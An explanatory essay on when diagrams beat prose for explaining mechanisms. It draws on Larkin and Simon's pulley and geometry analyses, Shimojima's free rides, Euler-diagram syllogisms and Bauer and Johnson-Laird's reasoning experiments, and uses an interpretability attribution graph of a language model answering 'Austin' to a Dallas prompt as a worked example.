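# When Diagrams Outperform Prose for Explaining Mechanisms

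## Diagrams, prose and explanations of mechanisms

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce a behaviour. Bicycle pumps, car brakes and the human heart are all mechanisms. Many researchers now also use the word for computations inside an artificial neural network. Writers can explain a mechanism in prose, which people read in sequence, or in a diagram, which lays the parts out on a surface. Textbooks, repair manuals and scientific papers usually mix the two, and their writers have to decide what to put in each.

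### What a mechanism is, and what readers want to know about it

Philosophers of science have defined mechanisms in several ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, Stuart Glennan gave arguably the first definition in 1996: a complex system that produces a behaviour because its parts interact according to direct causal laws. In 2002 he loosened this definition by replacing the laws with stable generalisations that relate a change in one part to a change in another. Between these two dates, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized" to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one.

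Definitions of a mechanism differ more in wording than in substance. Kaiser reports in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that most philosophers in this tradition accept two kinds of component: things, such as genes or muscle fibres, and what those things do. A mechanism also needs organisation. A handle, piston, cylinder, valves and hose lying in a heap on a workbench are not a pump.

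Readers use explanations of mechanisms for different purposes. Someone taking a tyre pump apart may only want to locate the inlet valve. A student may want to follow the causes from the push on the handle to the air entering the tyre. A designer wants to predict the effect of a change. For example, if the inlet valve sticks open, the downstroke pushes air back out through it and little reaches the tyre. An owner repairing a pump that delivers no air has to work back from the symptom to a cause, which is harder than prediction because a stuck valve, a worn piston seal and a split hose all produce much the same symptom.

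These jobs draw on different knowledge. The *structure* of a mechanism is how its parts are arranged. In a pump, for example, the piston fits inside the cylinder, with a valve at the far end. Researchers who study how people learn about devices use *function* to mean how the parts act in sequence to produce the outcome. Raising the piston lowers the pressure below it, so the inlet valve opens and air flows in. (Philosophers also use "function" for the job that the whole mechanism does, such as inflating a tyre.) A person can know the structure without the function, and many people could label every part of a pump without knowing which valve is open on the upstroke. Somebody who had memorised the sequence of events might also not recognise either valve in an actual pump.

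### Pictorial diagrams and node-link diagrams

The word "diagram" covers at least two quite different kinds of drawing. A *pictorial diagram* resembles its subject. The position, shape and (roughly) size of each part on the page stand for those of the real part. A cutaway drawing of a pump, for example, shows the piston inside the cylinder because that is where the real piston sits, and a reader who knows what a pump looks like can use that knowledge directly.

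A *node-link diagram* consists of labelled points, called nodes, and lines or arrows between them, called edges. A family tree is a familiar example. The nodes and edges do not represent things by looking like them, and the position of each node is largely up to whoever draws the diagram, because moving a node along with its edges does not change which nodes are connected. However, the edges need a stated meaning, because the same arrow could stand for "causes", "comes before", "is a parent of" or "sends data to".

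A *causal graph* is a node-link diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. A graph of the pump's upstroke could have an arrow from the handle's movement to the piston's, another from the piston's movement to the pressure in the cylinder, and one from the pressure to each valve. The handle's movement has no arrow to the pressure because it affects the pressure only through the piston. "Directly" is relative to the nodes included in the graph, so if the piston were left out, an arrow would run from the handle's movement to the pressure. Nodes can also represent things that aren't objects, such as pressure. A cutaway picture has to show pressure with shading, a label or a caption, because pressure has no outline to draw.

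A cutaway drawing shows a mechanism's structure but leaves the viewer to infer much of its function, unless the artist adds arrows or a series of frames. A causal graph does roughly the reverse, showing function and leaving much of the structure to the viewer. Prose can describe either structure or function.

### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

There is little choice between the two kinds of diagram for a neural network, because its working parts have no shape that a reader would recognise. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a fragment of one). It does this through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers called activations. Training sets the constants in this arithmetic, usually many millions or billions of them. Engineers choose the training procedure but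 do not design the resulting computation, so they have no blueprint showing how the model produced an answer.

Neurons, the network's individual units, are awkward to treat as the parts of a mechanism, because a single neuron is often active for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a direction or unit inside the network that tends to be active for a recognisable kind of input or output, such as text about Texas or moments when the next word is likely to be a capital city.

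A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each activation at some point in the network. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives a total that measures how strongly the corresponding feature is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, adds a causal condition that a feature's activity must affect the model's behaviour as well as accompany the concept in its label. The idea is still unsettled, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, describes its own notion of a feature as fuzzy and still evolving.

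Once researchers have identified a model's parts, they can ask how those parts interact. If a node-link diagram showed everything a model computes, a *circuit* would be a subgraph of it, a selection of nodes and edges, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of the idea. Some researchers look for a circuit that accounts for a whole capability and test it on a dataset of questions that use that capability. Others trace how the model arrived at its output for a single input.

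An *attribution graph* does the single-input job. Its nodes are mainly the features active on one prompt (the text that somebody gives the model), together with the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs, and "error" nodes that stand for whatever the features fail to capture. Its edges estimate how much each node contributed to the others and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, define the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* as

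$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. To take invented numbers, a source with activity 4 and connection strength 0.5 contributes 2, and another with activity 3 and strength −0.2 contributes −0.6. If those are the only edges that arrive at the target, it receives 1.4, and it becomes active if 1.4 is above its threshold. An attribution graph is thus a causal graph with quantities attached, and the quantities hold for one prompt only.

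The features in such a graph come from a second network, the "replacement model", which Ameisen and colleagues trained to imitate part of the original using components that are easier to interpret. The graph therefore describes the replacement and is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers check it by *intervention*, setting a part of the original model to a chosen value and seeing what changes downstream. The method also takes as given the model's attention, the operation that moves information from one position in the text to another, so a graph shows what information moved but not why it moved.

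Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph automatically, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to take in at a glance. The researchers therefore merge features with similar roles into a *supernode*, a group under one label. In one example, three separate features are active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. The prompt asks for an acronym, so only the first letter, D, matters, and the researchers merge the three features into one box. On a prompt about digital cameras, the same merger might hide something important.

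### The Dallas example, drawn and written

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model could do the same, or it could have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training, in which case it might not need the intermediate step of Texas.

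The researchers grouped features from this prompt's attribution graph into six supernodes. Three of them, *capital*, *state* and *Dallas*, correspond to words in the prompt. *Texas* contains features related to Texas but not to any particular city. The other two are named for the output their features promote. *Say a capital* makes the names of capital cities in general more likely, and *say Austin* makes the word "Austin" more likely. Sorting features this way takes judgement. For example, one feature in *say Austin* is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because its main effect on this prompt is to promote the word "Austin".

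As a node-link diagram, with the model's output at the bottom, their account looks like this:

```
   capital           Dallas            state
      |               |  |               |
      |               |  +-------+-------+
      v               |          v
say a capital         |        Texas
  |       |           |        |   |
  |       +-----------+--------+   |
  |                   v            |
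  |              say Austin        |
  |                   |            |
  +-------------------+------------+
                      v
               output: Austin
```

All influence runs downwards, and where several lines join above an arrowhead, each of them contributes to the node below. Positions on the page have no other meaning. Lindsey and colleagues likewise note beside one of their figures that they placed the boxes for convenience, and that a box's position need not match a layer of the model or a place in the text.

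Here is the same account in prose:

> The Dallas features, with some help from the "state" features, activate features that represent Texas. In parallel, the "capital" features activate a group that pushes the model towards naming a capital city, without favoring any particular one. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together make "Austin" a likely next word, partly by acting on the output directly and partly by activating another group of features that promote "Austin" specifically. The Dallas features also act on this last group without going through the Texas features.

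Both versions are heavily simplified. Lindsey and colleagues stress that the diagram leaves out much of the underlying graph, and they describe such simplifications as subjective. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, including the Dallas prompt. That prompt has since become a stock example. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses almost the same wording with Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

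To find out what feeds *say Austin*, a reader of the diagram can follow the lines from that node up to *say a capital*, *Dallas* and *Texas*. A reader of the paragraph has to collect the same causes from separate sentences, and people often claim that diagrams save this kind of search. But the paragraph makes clear that "state" plays only a supporting part, while in the diagram its line looks just like the one from *Dallas*. The paragraph also explains what the capital-naming features do, which a newcomer might not gather from the label *say a capital*.

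Prediction requires more of the reader. Suppose someone switched off the Texas features and activated California features instead. A reader who knows that Sacramento is California's capital, which neither version states, can work out from either one that the capital-naming branch should carry on as before and that the answer should move towards Sacramento. The reader also has to decide whether the shortcut from *Dallas* is strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin", and neither version gives the strengths.

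A reader can trace a fault the same way. If the model had answered "Houston", the error would point to the capital-naming branch, since Houston is in Texas but is not its capital. An answer of "Sacramento" would point to the Texas branch.

Most of the paragraph's content could be added to the diagram with thicker lines or longer labels, and more sentences could describe everything in the diagram. In *Explanation in two dimensions*, Perini argues that words can express what the diagrams in molecular biology contain, and asks why biologists still often use diagrams to present their hypotheses. One reason she gives is that some diagrams make it easy to understand information that readers could not otherwise follow. On that view, the choice between drawing and writing depends on what a reader can do with the result. A reader may want to find a part, follow a chain of causes, predict what a change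 will do or track down a fault. Which of these does a diagram serve better, which does prose, and when does the reader need both?

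## How a diagram reduces searching and inference

Larkin and Simon (1987) analyzed two paper-and-pencil problems in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, and much of the later research on diagrams starts from their analysis. They argued that a diagram can help a reader even when it contains no more information than the matching sentences, because the position of information on the page affects how much the reader has to search and how many facts they have to infer.

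### Two ways of being equivalent

Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A telephone directory sorted by surname and the same directory sorted by number are informationally equivalent, because re-sorting either one produces the other. They are not computationally equivalent, because finding a number from a surname is much faster in the directory sorted by surname.

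Larkin and Simon admit that "easily" and "quickly" are loose terms, because the difficulty of an inference depends on what the reader can do as well as on what the page contains. They therefore treat a representation as data together with the operations that somebody performs on them. The data are on the paper, and the operations are rules in the reader's head of the form "if these conditions hold, add this conclusion". To use a rule, the reader has to find items on the page that might meet its conditions (*search*), see that they do meet them (*recognition*) and draw the conclusion (*inference*). The reader has only the layout of the data as a guide to where to look next.

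A *sentential representation* holds its data in a single sequence, so each item is next only to the items before and after it. A *diagrammatic representation* indexes its data by location on a plane. Several items can share a location, a location can have many neighbours, and a reader who looks at a location sees everything there. To keep the comparison fair, Larkin and Simon began with a problem in English, turned it into a list of formal statements, and then replaced the names of objects with locations to make the diagrammatic version.

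### The pulley problem

Their first problem has two weights, three pulleys and some ropes, all at rest. The first weight hangs from one end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the other end of that rope helps to hold up the second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C helps to hold up the second weight. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, and the pulleys turn without friction. How many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

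Larkin and Simon report that everyone they had watched with this problem reached for a pencil and drew something like this:

```
 =================== ceiling ===================
            |                        |
            | t                      | z
            |                        |
       +-- (B) --+                   |
       |         |                   |
       | x       | y                 |
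       |         |                   |
       |         +------- (C) -------+
       |                   |
   +- (A) -+               | s
   |       |               |
   | p     | q             |
   |       |               |
  [W1]    [========= W2 =========]
```

The small letters name stretches of rope. The solver needs four rules. A rope that holds up a weight on its own carries that weight. The two stretches of a rope on either side of a pulley carry the same load. A rope tied to the pulley itself carries the sum of the loads on those two stretches. And if a weight hangs from exactly two ropes, it equals the sum of their loads. If the first weight is 1, the solution takes seven steps:

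| Step | Conclusion | Statements checked in the list | Move in the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p carries 1, since the first weight hangs from p alone | 25 | first weight to p |
| 2 | q carries 1, since p and q pass over pulley A | 7 | p to q |
| 3 | x carries 1 + 1 = 2, since it holds up pulley A | 20 | q to x |
| 4 | y carries 2, since x and y pass over pulley B | 19 | x to y |
| 5 | z carries 2, since y and z pass under pulley C | 14 | y to z |
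| 6 | s carries 2 + 2 = 4, since it hangs from pulley C | 22 | z to s |
| 7 | the second weight is 1 + 4 = 5, since it hangs from q and s alone | 31 | s to second weight |
| Total | the ratio is 5:1 | 138 | 7 moves |

The third column comes from a simple model of a solver reading a list of 25 statements, such as "the first weight hangs from p". The solver starts at the top and, after each step, resumes where they found the last useful item. New conclusions go on the end of the list, and the solver checks those first. Step 1 takes 25 checks because its rule applies only if no other rope holds up the first weight, and the solver has to read the whole list to confirm that. Step 7 has a similar condition and takes 31 checks because the list has grown by six conclusions by then.

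In the drawing, each step ends where the next begins, and the solver never has more than two neighbouring places to choose from. At three points a solver might try the wrong rule, but each attempt fails at once because the rule needs a number that is still missing. Larkin and Simon give no total for the drawing to compare with the 138. They call the saving large because they assume that moving to a neighbouring place is easy.

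The drawing also saves the solver from keeping track of names. In the list, only the label "q" shows that the rope passing over pulley A also holds up the second weight. The drawing shows that rope as a single line, and someone could solve the problem without any letters.

The diagram and the prose version require the same seven inferences, so in this problem the diagram reduces only the searching. A more powerful rule would shorten the reasoning in either version. For example, the rule about two stretches of one rope replaces an argument from Newton's laws that a beginner might have to work through each time.

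### The geometry proof

The second problem shows a different way a diagram reduces work. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and cross each other between the parallels, forming an hourglass shape. One of the crossing lines halves the part of the other that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the two triangles in the hourglass are congruent, meaning they have the same size and shape.

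The proof takes four inferences. The two halves of the bisected line are equal. The two angles that face each other at the crossing point are equal. The angles at the outer ends of the two halves are equal because they are alternate angles between parallel lines. The triangles therefore match in two angles and the side between them, so they are congruent.

But the wording of the problem mentions no angles, and it mentions the triangles only when it asks for the proof. A solver who has only the list must construct them before applying any of the rules. Larkin and Simon wrote a program that does this with "perceptual" rules, which add the points, segments, angles and triangles that anybody would see in a drawing. Two crossing lines make four angles, so the program has to label the two sides of each line to tell the angles apart. The program began with 15 elements. Its perceptual rules added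 78 more in 41 steps, and its geometry rules then added 10 in 5 steps, the last of which the proof did not need. So 41 of the 46 steps were spent identifying the elements to reason about.

After the perceptual rules finish, Larkin and Simon's printed list has 48 elements, so finding a particular one still takes about 24 checks on average. A geometry rule typically has about ten conditions, so looking for each separately takes roughly 240 checks. In a drawing, the items a rule needs usually sit at one or two points, so the same estimate gives 24 to 48 checks. The drawing saves fewer checks for the final rule, which compares the two triangles and involves four locations.

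Most of the gain depends on Larkin and Simon's assumption that a diagram and the human visual system together supply the perceptual inferences "at essentially zero cost". They were fairly cautious about which inferences they counted as perceptual. Their program recognizes angles and triangles directly but has to work out which angles are alternate angles, although a practised geometer may see those directly too.

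### Diagrams of things that have no shape

Pulleys and triangles are spatial to begin with, but Larkin and Simon found the same advantages in several "artificial" diagrams, which use space to stand for something else. This suggests that a diagram can help without resembling its subject, which matters for node-link diagrams because their subjects often have no shape.

The economist's graph of supply and demand has quantity along the bottom and price up the side. The demand line slopes down, the supply line slopes up, and the market settles where they cross. Suppose the government charges manufacturers a fixed tax on each unit. A reader can redraw the supply line higher by the amount of the tax and see from the new crossing that the price has gone up by less than the tax and the quantity has gone down.

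The algebra needs more steps. For example, if buyers want 100 − *P* units at price *P* and sellers offer *P* − 20, supply equals demand at a price of 60, with 40 units sold. With a tax of 10, sellers offer *P* − 30, so the price rises to 65 and the quantity falls to 35. A reader would have to repeat this with other numbers, or solve it in general, to find that a flatter demand line means a smaller rise in price and a bigger fall in quantity. On the graph, the reader can see this just by tilting the demand line.

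Physics students learn to draw *free-body diagrams*, which show one object with an arrow for every force acting on it. For a train of two cars, the student draws each car separately, so each drawing contains exactly the forces that go into one equation. If the forward arrow is longer than the backward arrows combined, the student can also see that the car is speeding up. Novices often break the convention of keeping each object's forces separate, for instance by drawing a force that acts on the second car in the first car's diagram. The forces for one equation are then no longer all in one place.

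Larkin and Simon give no counts for these examples. They point to features that the drawings share with the pulley and the hourglass. These shared features support the view that a diagram can help without depicting a physical space, but they give little indication of how much.

### How well the argument holds up

Larkin and Simon compared two models of a problem solver rather than timing people, and the difference between the models depends on how they built them.

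The solver with the list has no index and reads in a fixed order. Steps 1 and 7 of the pulley problem account for 56 of its 138 checks, mostly because it has to confirm that no other rope is involved. Adding the word "only" to a couple of statements could remove many of those checks. The solver with the drawing is assumed to take in everything at a location without searching. That seems reasonable for three pulleys, but less so for a drawing with dozens of crossing lines, where following one line to its end is itself a search. The model also excludes translation between formats, although everyone Larkin and Simon observed made a sketch. For those people, the real disadvantage of the sentences was the effort of drawing the sketch, plus any mistakes in it.

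They are careful about how far the claim extends. A diagram allows its author to put together the things that a reader will use together, but nothing guarantees that the author does so. Every diagram also makes some facts easy to see, and those may be facts that nobody needs. Readers must have the right procedures as well. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon reply that students who have no rules for reasoning from a diagram will find it largely useless. (How much prior knowledge changes the value of a diagram is a large subject in itself.)

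This account did not settle the question for psychologists. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote a 1992 complaint that, despite plenty of evidence that pictures help people understand text, nobody had a clear idea of the mental processes responsible. They thought the complaint applied equally to learning and problem solving with graphics in general.

Cheng (2004), in *Why Diagrams Are (Sometimes) Six Times Easier than Words*, tested the model on people. Participants solved three versions of the pulley problem, which differed in complexity, using diagrams, tables or sentences. The diagrams made the problem up to six times easier than the sentences did. But two predictions that Cheng derived from the model failed. Tables should have been easier than sentences because they give each item a place, but overall they were not. The diagrams' proportional advantage should also have grown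 as the problem became more complex and the list longer, but it stayed much the same.

Cheng suggests that the participants may have used the diagram's structure to recognise a path to the solution and plan along it. If so, Larkin and Simon were right that the diagram makes the problem easier, but savings in search explain only part of the difference. A sixfold gap between two versions of one problem is not unusual. Cheng (2016) also cites the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, where people can take up to sixteen times as long on one version as on an equivalent one.

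### Conclusions that a drawing supplies for nothing

In the geometry problem, somebody who draws the four lines has also drawn the triangles, whether or not they meant to. Atsushi Shimojima described this effect in a 1996 thesis and later in a book, and called it a *free ride*. Suppose that everyone who visited Denmark also visited Germany, and that no one visited both Germany and Mali. Draw a circle for the visitors to each country. The Denmark circle has to go inside the Germany circle, and the Mali circle has to stay outside it. The Denmark and Mali circles then cannot overlap, so the drawing also records that no one visited both Denmark and Mali. A reader of the two sentences would have to infer this. (The same coupling can also force the person drawing to commit to something they didn't mean to assert.)

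Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima, in *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, turned the idea into a definition. They call an arrangement of symbols that asserts something true or false a *meaning-carrying relationship*. A sentence such as "everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany" has only one, the whole sentence. An *Euler diagram*, a drawing of circles, has one for each pair of circles and others for larger groups. To *observe* a statement is to restate what some of these relationships already assert, without asserting anything stronger. Anything else that follows has to be inferred.

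Let *A* and *B* be two sets of statements that are true in exactly the same circumstances, where a whole diagram counts as one statement. Write *O*(*A*) for everything observable from *A*. The *observational advantages* of *B* over *A* are then

$$\mathrm{OA}(B, A) = O(B) \setminus O(A)$$

that is, the statements that a reader can observe from *B* but not from *A*. A free ride has to meet a further condition, that everything in *A* is observable from *B*, as it would be if somebody had made *B* by translating *A*.

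By this definition, a diagram does not always have an advantage over sentences. Stapleton and colleagues compare two sentences, which state that *P* and *Q* are the same set and that *P* and *R* have no members in common, with a pair of Euler diagrams that have the same combined meaning. Neither diagram on its own shows *P* and *R* as separate, so a reader can observe that fact from the sentences but has to infer it from the diagrams. In some other diagrams, such as the existential graphs that some logicians use, each drawing makes a single assertion, just as a sentence does.

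*Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (Blake, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) tested whether free rides help people. In the first study, 404 people each answered 20 questions. Each question gave five sentences about visitors to five countries and five options, one of which was correct. One group saw only the sentences, while three other groups also saw the same facts in a linear, Venn or Euler diagram. The linear diagrams showed each country as a horizontal line that overlapped with others where they shared visitors. The Venn diagrams always had the same five overlapping ellipses, with shading over the combinations that contained nobody.

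All three types offered the same free rides, but they did not help equally. People chose the right option 51% of the time with the sentences alone, 91% with an Euler diagram, 88% with a linear diagram and 51% with a Venn diagram. On questions about whether one group of visitors included another, Venn diagrams made people less accurate, at 50% compared with 60% for the sentences alone. The Venn figures may be too high, since 54 people assigned to that group did not finish, compared with 11 in the Euler group.

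Shimojima had allowed for something like this when he wrote that a free ride saves the reader from deducing a fact but not from finding and interpreting it in the diagram. The circles of an Euler diagram are easy to pick out. In a Venn diagram of five sets, the other ellipses cut each ellipse into 16 pieces, and the reader has to work out which pieces are unshaded and what they have in common, so a conclusion that the diagram shows can still be hard to see. Blake and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. In a second study, people saw either the sentences or a diagram but never both, and all three types of diagram beat the sentences, so the trouble with Venn diagrams in the first study might have had something to do with showing them alongside the sentences.

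### Counting edges in the Dallas circuit

Larkin and Simon's count works just as well on the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced for the Dallas prompt. The node-link diagram of that circuit has nine edges, and as a list of sentences it reads:

1. *Capital* feeds *say a capital*.
2. *Dallas* feeds *Texas*.
3. *Dallas* feeds *say Austin*.
4. *State* feeds *Texas*.
5. *Say a capital* feeds *say Austin*.
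6. *Say a capital* feeds the output.
7. *Texas* feeds *say Austin*.
8. *Texas* feeds the output.
9. *Say Austin* feeds the output.

The list and the diagram are informationally equivalent, since a reader could rebuild either from the other. To find every direct input to *say Austin* in the list, a reader has to check all nine sentences. Sentences 3, 5 and 7 contain the inputs, but any unread sentence might contain another. In the diagram, the reader finds *say Austin* and follows three lines upwards.

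The diagram saves even more searching when the reader also traces indirect inputs. A reader who searches the list for one name at a time makes a full pass for *say Austin*, one for each of its three inputs, and one each for *capital* and *state*, which the reader finds along the way. That is six passes, or 54 checks. In the diagram, the reader follows six lines: three into *say Austin*, two into *Texas* and one into *say a capital*.

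| Question | List, one name at a time | List, one pass from the bottom | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| What feeds *say Austin* directly? | 9 sentences | 9 sentences | 3 lines |
| What feeds it directly or indirectly? | 54 sentences | 9 sentences | 6 lines |

The middle column is there because the 54 assumes a reader who searches inefficiently. A reader who starts at sentence 9, reads upwards and notes each new name that leads to *say Austin* will collect all five inputs in one pass. This works only because the list puts causes before effects, and the reader has to remember the names while reading. A writer could also answer the direct question in one sentence: "*Say Austin* has three inputs, which are *Dallas*, *Texas* and *say a capital*." For a circuit of this size, much of the diagram's advantage over a list disappears when the writer arranges the sentences to suit the question. But the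 writer would have to know the question in advance, whereas the same diagram works just as well for finding what feeds *Texas*.

The diagram also has something like an observational advantage. No single sentence in the list states that *Dallas* reaches *say Austin* by two routes, one of them through *Texas*, but a reader of the diagram can see the line from *Dallas* fork. Stapleton and colleagues make a similar point about a metro map, where a passenger can see the link between two stations without taking in the rest of the network. Whether a longer route counts as observed or inferred depends on what the notation's designers meant it to assert. Readers of the Dallas diagram also have to know its convention for joined lines, or they could easily connect the wrong nodes.

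In theory, a diagram saves more searching as the graph grows. In a pruned attribution graph with, say, 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, reading through the list of edges once takes 20,000 checks. The average node in the diagram has only about 67 lines running into it, so by Larkin and Simon's reckoning the diagram reduces searching by a factor of about 300. But nobody could pick out 67 lines among 20,000 by eye, so the assumption that attention moves easily from place to place fails where the predicted saving is greatest. Merging features into supernodes makes that assumption reasonable again but leaves out information.

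The count also leaves out the work of deciding what the nodes are, which comes before both the nine sentences and the drawing. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a LessWrong post, describes how its author spent several days printing out activations for the Dallas graph and annotating them by hand.

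## What diagrams cannot express: alternatives, absence and generality

Readers can turn the nine Dallas sentences into the Dallas diagram and back because each sentence states one definite fact about two named groups of features. Explanations of mechanisms also need to express alternatives, absence and generality. A mechanic may know that either the inlet valve or the outlet valve of a pump has stuck, without knowing which. A manual may state that a pump has no pressure gauge, or that every pump of a certain make needs oil. Sentences express these facts with "or", "no" and "every", but a plain drawing of a pump has no equivalent for these words.

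### Why a drawing has to be definite

The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley noticed that the word "triangle" covers every triangle, while a drawn triangle always has particular angles and sides. *Implementing Logics in Diagrams* (Stenning and Oberlander, 1992) builds a theory of graphics on this observation. In that theory, a representational system has *specificity* if its users must settle details that a sentence could leave open.

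Their definitions rely on *models*, the situations in which a representation would be true. In a *primitively specific* system, each diagram has exactly one model. In a *limited-abstraction* system, conventions allow one diagram to have several models. The abstraction is limited because some collections of situations still have no single diagram that covers exactly those situations.

In a later paper, *Spatial Inclusion and Analogy for Set Membership* (1994), Stenning and Oberlander give examples of information that a picture cannot leave out. Nobody can draw two elements without showing whether they are the same element, or put one to the right of another without also showing that it isn't to the left. A sentence, however, can mention "the leaking part" and "the inlet valve" without specifying whether they are the same thing.

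They argue that this restriction makes diagrams easy to reason with, because a definite drawing leaves fewer possibilities to consider. For the same reason, a diagram can get in the way when a task depends on keeping possibilities open.

Geometers get around the restriction by drawing a lopsided triangle and using none of its particular features in the proof. A single drawing is still better at refuting a general claim than at supporting one. Stenning and Oberlander describe an early theorem-proving program by Herbert Gelernter, which checked each intermediate goal against a diagram and dropped any that was false there. This allowed the program to find proofs that had been intractable. But the check did not help in proving that two lines differ in length, because two lines in an arbitrary drawing nearly always do.

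### A syllogism in Euler's circles

A syllogism draws a conclusion about two groups from two statements that each link one of them to a shared third group. If all artists are beekeepers and some chemists are not, what follows about artists and chemists?

Leonhard Euler drew a circle for each group. If every region in a drawing has to contain somebody, the system is primitively specific, and "all artists are beekeepers" needs two drawings: one with the artists' circle inside the beekeepers' circle and one with the two circles identical. "Some chemists are not beekeepers" needs three, because the chemists' circle could contain the beekeepers' circle, overlap it or lie apart from it. To combine the two statements, a reader has to consider six pairs of drawings, some of which combine in more than one way. According to Stenning and Oberlander, psychologists had usually interpreted Euler's circles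 this way, although logic teachers had not.

Their own method needs one drawing per statement. A region now stands for people whom the statement *allows*, and shading marks people who *must* exist. The reader then takes four steps:

1. For "all artists are beekeepers", draw the artists' circle inside the beekeepers' circle and shade it.
2. For "some chemists are not beekeepers", draw two overlapping circles and shade the part of the chemists' circle that lies outside the beekeepers' circle.
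3. Lay one drawing over the other so that the beekeepers' circles coincide, with as much overlap between artists and chemists as the statements allow.
4. Look for a shaded region that no line has cut.

The diagram below shows the result, with boxes instead of circles and A, B and C for artists, beekeepers and chemists. The slashes mark the one shaded region that remains whole.

```
+-------------- B --------------+
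|                               |
|   +------ A ------+           |
|   |               |           |
|   |       +-------+-----------+------ C ------+
|   |       |       |           | / / / / / / / |
|   |       |       |           | / / / / / / / |
|   |       +-------+-----------+---------------+
|   |               |           |
|   +---------------+           |
|                               |
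+-------------------------------+
```

The chemists' outline cuts the artists' region in two. There are artists, but they could all be on either side of the cut, so we can't conclude anything from this region. The artists' outline cannreach the region on the right, because it must stay inside the beekeepers' outline. So there must be chemists who are neither beekeepers nor artists, which means some chemists are not artists.

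Specificity helps here because every point on the page is either inside or outside each outline. The separation between the artists and the chemists on the right is therefore what Shimojima calls a free ride.

The drawing also covers many situations at once. If there is at least one artist, as the traditional syllogism assumes, then all, some but not all, or none of the artists may be chemists, which makes three possibilities. The beekeepers who are not artists may include chemists, non-chemists, both or neither, which makes four. The drawing therefore has 3 × 4 = 12 models.

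### Why "or" causes trouble

The method depends on a peculiarity of syllogisms. Stenning and Oberlander point out that any two premises with a valid conclusion establish that at least one fully described type of individual exists, such as a chemist who is neither a beekeeper nor an artist. The reader only has to find the region for that type.

A single drawing by itself usually can't express an argument that uses "or". Suppose that a pump's inlet or outlet valve has stuck, and that either fault stops air from reaching the tyre. Then no air reaches the tyre, but we don't know which valve has stuck. A cutaway drawing has to show each valve as stuck or working, so the reader needs several drawings, or one drawing and a rule for interpreting it.

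Pineda, Lee and Garza, in *Abstraction, Visualisation and Graphical Proof*, trace the difficulty of showing alternatives to how people combine diagrams. Laying one drawing over another adds its information to what is already there, so the two together naturally mean "this *and* that". No way of laying drawings together means "this *or* that" as naturally, so the person drawing has to add a symbol and explain it.

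### An experiment with "or"

In *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993) tested whether diagrams could help people reason with "or". In one problem, the premises are that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. The task is to work out what follows.

Five situations are possible. If Julia is in Atlanta, Raphael may or may not be in Tacoma and Paul may or may not be in Philadelphia, which gives four. If she isn't, Raphael must be in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia, which gives the fifth. So Julia is in Atlanta, or both men are in those cities. People find this problem very hard, and Bauer and Johnson-Laird attribute the difficulty to holding several situations in mind at once.

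In the first experiment's diagrams, an oval stood for a city, a square box meant "or both", and a crossed circle meant "or, but not both". People reached correct conclusions 28% of the time with these diagrams and 32% with words, so the diagrams did not help.

The second experiment used pieces and slots. Participants had to complete a path from one side of the figure to the other by fitting pieces that stood for people into slots that stood for cities. In outline, the figure for the Julia problem worked like this:

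```
       +--[Raphael in Tacoma]--+    +--[Julia in Atlanta]------+
 start-+                       +----+                          +-end
       +--[Julia in Atlanta]---+    +--[Paul in Philadelphia]--+
```

Filling either slot completes that stretch of the path. Julia's piece was shaped like a barbell, so it filled both of her slots at once. When a problem ruled out "both", each piece had an attachment that blocked the other's slot.

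The participants were 48 Princeton undergraduates with no training in formal logic, in four groups of 12. Two groups had problems about people and places, and two had problems about switches and lights. In each pair, one group had diagrams and the other had words. Everyone solved four problems.

| | Pieces and slots | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 74% | 46% |
| Average time, including wrong answers | 99 seconds | 135 seconds |

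The subject matter made no difference. With the two formats combined, Bauer and Johnson-Laird still found that problems allowing "both" were harder (45% correct) than problems that ruled it out (76%).

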